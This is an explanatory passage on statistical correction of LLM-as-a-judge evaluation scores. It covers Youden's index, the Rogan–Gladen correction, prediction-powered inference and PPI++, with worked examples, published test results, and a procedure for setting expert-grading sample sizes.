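Let $\theta$ be a model's true score, the share of its answers that experts would accept. The answers that the grader accepts are of two kinds: right answers that it recognizes, and wrong answers that it fails to catch. The observed score $p$ is the sum of the two:

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

The grader in the earlier invented example had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 60%, estimated from 200 expert grades. The table shows how it affects two models' scores.

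| | True score | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 70.5% | 10.0% | 80.5% |
| Model B | 60% | 56.4% | 16.0% | 72.4% |
| Gap | 15 points | | | 8.1 points |

The weaker model gains more because more of its answers are wrong, and the grader accepts 40% of those.

With $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, the formula becomes a straight line:

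$$p = (1 - q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

The slope $J$, known as Youden's index, is 0.54 here, so each point of real improvement adds about half a point to the observed score. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1, while a grader that accepts every answer has a $J$ of 0 and its scores contain no information about the models.

Grading errors can also lower a model's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader overstates low scores and understates high ones. For this grader, the change occurs at a true score of $0.40/0.46 = 87\%$, so a model with a true score of 95% would get 91.3%.

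### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For model A this gives $(0.805 - 0.40)/0.54 = 75\%$, and for model B $(0.724 - 0.40)/0.54 = 60\%$. The correction recovers both true scores exactly, but only because the example assumes the error rates are exactly right. The specificity of 60% was estimated from only 50 wrong answers and could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

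| If specificity is really | Model A's corrected score | Model B's corrected score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 66% | 46% | 20 points |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 74% | 80% | 68% | 12 points |

Model A stays ahead in every row, but its lead could be 12 points or 20. A full margin of error also has to include the uncertainty in the sensitivity and in the observed score. If the grader marks $n$ answers, and the error rates come from $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers, the standard error is approximately

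$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

With 10,000 automatically graded answers, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for model A and 11 for model B. Grading more answers automatically would hardly reduce these margins, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 expert grades.

If those 200 answers are a random sample of model A's answers, the experts' grades alone give a score of 75% with a margin of only 6 points. The evaluator would get a more precise score by ignoring the grader than by using it with this correction. The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the score from the experts' grades alone. For a model with a true score of 75%, the minimum is about 88%.

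Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two LLM answers is better. They estimated six models' win rates from GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, using a tenth of the human votes to measure its errors. Over 100 random splits of the data, the method worked as intended, with the 95% intervals containing the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven judges tested on this data was accurate enough to improve on using human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

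The correction can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalog. For the film catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of conversations where an LLM judge flagged none, and no formula can recover missed defects from a count of zero.

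### When the grader treats models differently

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose a third model, C, has the same true score as B, 60%, but writes more convincing wrong answers, so that the grader's specificity on them is only 40%. C's observed score is $0.94 \times 0.60 + 0.60 \times 0.40 = 80.4\%$, which is 8 points above B's. Correcting both scores with the shared specificity of 60% gives 60% for B and 75% for C. The correction increases C's false lead from 8 points to 15 because it divides every difference by $J$, real or not.

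BEM, the cross-encoder trained on answer equivalence, shows that real graders treat systems differently. Bulian and colleagues compared BEM's scores for three question-answering systems on *SQuAD* with scores based on human ratings. All figures are in percent.

| Grader | BiDAF | XLNet | Luke | Luke's lead over XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.62 | 88.60 | 89.76 | 1.16 |
| Token F1 | 80.79 | 94.15 | 94.99 | 0.84 |
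| BEM | 84.60 | 96.00 | 97.03 | 1.03 |
| People | 83.25 | 96.67 | 96.76 | 0.09 |

BEM's scores for the two better systems were within 0.7 points of the human scores, much closer than token F1's. But people scored the two systems almost equally, while BEM scored Luke a full point above XLNet. Grading errors can only shrink a gap if they occur at the same rates for both systems, so BEM must have rejected a larger share of XLNet's right answers, accepted a larger share of Luke's wrong ones, or both. Leading systems are often only a point apart, so even this small error matters.

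A benchmark score also depends on the number of reference answers. When Bulian and colleagues gave BEM a single reference per question instead of all of them (three on average), XLNet's score fell from 96.00% to 92.13%. Token F1 fell further, from 94.15% to 86.63%. Scores from two evaluations are therefore hard to compare if one used more references per question, even with the same grader.

### Ranking models correctly

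Some evaluators only need to know which model is better. Li and colleagues measure this with pairwise ranking accuracy, the share of model pairs that a grader puts in the same order as people do. For $N$ models,

$$\text{pairwise ranking accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order as the human ranking}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

They calculated it on six datasets, each with answers from three models. Their own grader, PEDANTS, ranked all three models correctly on four of the six. On the datasets with longer answers, BERTScore agreed with people on single answers more often than exact match did, but it still ranked models inconsistently. Three models form only three pairs, and a random order is right one time in six, so a perfect ranking on one dataset is weak evidence.

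Pairwise ranking accuracy also does not reflect the size of the gaps between scores. In the *SQuAD* table, BEM, token F1 and exact match all score 100% because they rank the three systems as people do. Yet exact match puts BiDAF almost 12 points too low, and BEM gets full credit for ordering two systems that people scored almost equally. The measure is most useful when the human scores are clearly different, and an evaluator should report those scores with it.

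### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a score doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measures how far off the grader's score is on a random sample of answers that experts have also graded, and subtracts that error from its score on the rest:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat{y}_j - y_j)$$

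Among the answers without expert grades, $\hat{p}$ is the share that the grader accepts. For each of the $m$ answers in the sample, $\hat{y}_j$ is the grader's verdict and $y_j$ is the expert's, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions, and experts grade a random sample of 200 answers. They accept 150 (75%) and the grader accepts 161 (80.5%), so the grader's score is 5.5 points too high on the sample. On the other 9,800 answers, the grader accepts 79%. The estimate of the share experts would accept is therefore $79 - 5.5 = 73.5\%$. The method makes no assumptions about how the grader works, and a more accurate grader gives a narrower confidence interval.

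Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined the method by adding a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the grader counts:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

This version starts from the experts' result, $\bar{y} = 75\%$. The grader accepted a slightly larger share of answers in the sample (80.5%) than in the rest (79%), which suggests that the sample had a slightly larger share of right answers than average. The estimate should therefore be a little below 75%, and $\lambda$ determines how far below.

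For right-or-wrong grades, the best weight $\lambda$ is close to the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of rejected answers that were right. In the sample, the grader accepted 161 answers, of which 141 were right (88%), and rejected 39, of which 9 were right (23%). With a slight adjustment for the sample's size, the weight is 0.63. Other values of $\lambda$ give the other methods. For example, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that $\lambda = 1/J$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction.

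| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades only | 0 | 75.0% | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.63 | 74.1% | ±4.9 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 1 | 73.5% | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.85 | 72.2% | ±8.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it relies too heavily on a mediocre grader. PPI++ gives a poor grader a weight near 0, so with a reasonably large sample its estimate should be no worse than one based on the experts' grades alone.

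The main disadvantage of PPI++ is that each model needs its own expert grades. Subtracting model A's error of 5.5 points from model B's observed 72.4% would give 66.9%, but B's true score is 60%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction, because its error rates can carry over from one model to another. They did not carry over to model C, however, and an evaluator can only check whether they apply to a new model by having experts grade some of its answers. Those same grades could be used for PPI++.

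### How the corrections did in tests

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They used a tenth of the votes, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, to correct the verdicts of two LLM judges. On a 100-point scale, the 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Without correction, some intervals never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

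PPI++ clearly performed best in this comparison, but the judges seem to have contributed nothing. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak ($J$ between 0.14 and 0.46), and no correction can extract much information from such verdicts.

Fiedler tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. Two LLM judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the judge.

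| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better, but the uncorrected scores put it well behind, and the shared correction made the error far worse. The 95% interval after that correction ran from −49 to −19, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong answer. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but misestimated the gap, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, just missed the true value.

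The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is a clear warning. The mathematics result is more worrying because the difference in $J$ was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind Qwen when the two models were practically tied. These judges were presumably so weak because they had no answer key. A grader that is given the reference answer, such as BERT-as-a-Judge, would probably distort a comparison much less.

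Benchmark scores can need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings of a difference in about 37% of cases where none existed, instead of the intended 5%. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error but a slight preference for one system's style produces a small, consistent difference that a statistical test easily detects. Correction with prediction-powered inference brought the rate of false findings back to about 5%.

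### A working procedure

The experts should grade every compared model's answers to the same random sample of questions. This cancels some of the effect of chance differences in question difficulty. As in any test of a grader, these answers must not be ones the evaluator used to tune the grader's threshold or prompt. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments after looking at disagreements count as tuning.

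Spending most of the experts' time on rejected answers, as earlier evidence suggested, is a good way to find faulty references, but a random sample is better for measuring a score. In the example with 200 expert grades, a random sample gives a margin of 4.9 points. Taking 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers and weighting them properly would raise it to 5.4, and without the weighting the estimate would be badly wrong. An evaluator can still send extra rejected answers to the experts, as long as the grades for those extra answers are left out of the calculation. Evaluators also shouldn't use earlier results to choose which answers the experts grade. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume the choice doesn't depend on those results.

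How many grades the experts need to give depends on the grader. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts', then $m$ expert grades out of $N$ answers are worth about

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)}$$

expert grades without a grader. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.35, so 200 expert grades are worth about 304. With a better grader, at $\rho^2 = 0.8$, they would be worth about 930. The next table applies this to a model with a true score of 75% and 10,000 answers.

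| Margin of error wanted | No grader | Grader with $\rho^2 = 0.35$ | Grader with $\rho^2 = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 290 expert grades | 190 | 60 |
| ±3 points | 800 | 540 | 170 |
| ±2 points | 1,800 | 1,250 | 420 |

These numbers are per model. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades per model and treats 15 as the minimum. Thirty is enough for the statistics to work but not for a precise score. With the weaker grader in the table, the margin would be about 13 points. Arawjo also suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and dropping the grader if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, because the experts' grades alone would then be about as informative.

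To estimate each model's score, the evaluator multiplies the share of answers that the grader accepted by the share of those that were right in the sample, does the same for the rejected answers, and adds the two products. In the example this gives $0.79 \times 0.876 + 0.21 \times 0.231 = 74\%$. Chen and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to PPI++ for right-or-wrong grades and large samples. The report should give the raw and corrected scores with their intervals, the number of expert grades, and the sensitivity and specificity for each model. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim if $J$ is low for one model or clearly different between two, rather than picking the method with the most favorable result.

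The evaluator needs new expert grades after adding a new model to the comparison, or when the subject, language or style of the answers changes. If only the grader, its threshold or its prompt changes, the evaluator can run the new version on the answers the experts have already graded and recalculate its errors, provided that nobody used those answers to design the change.
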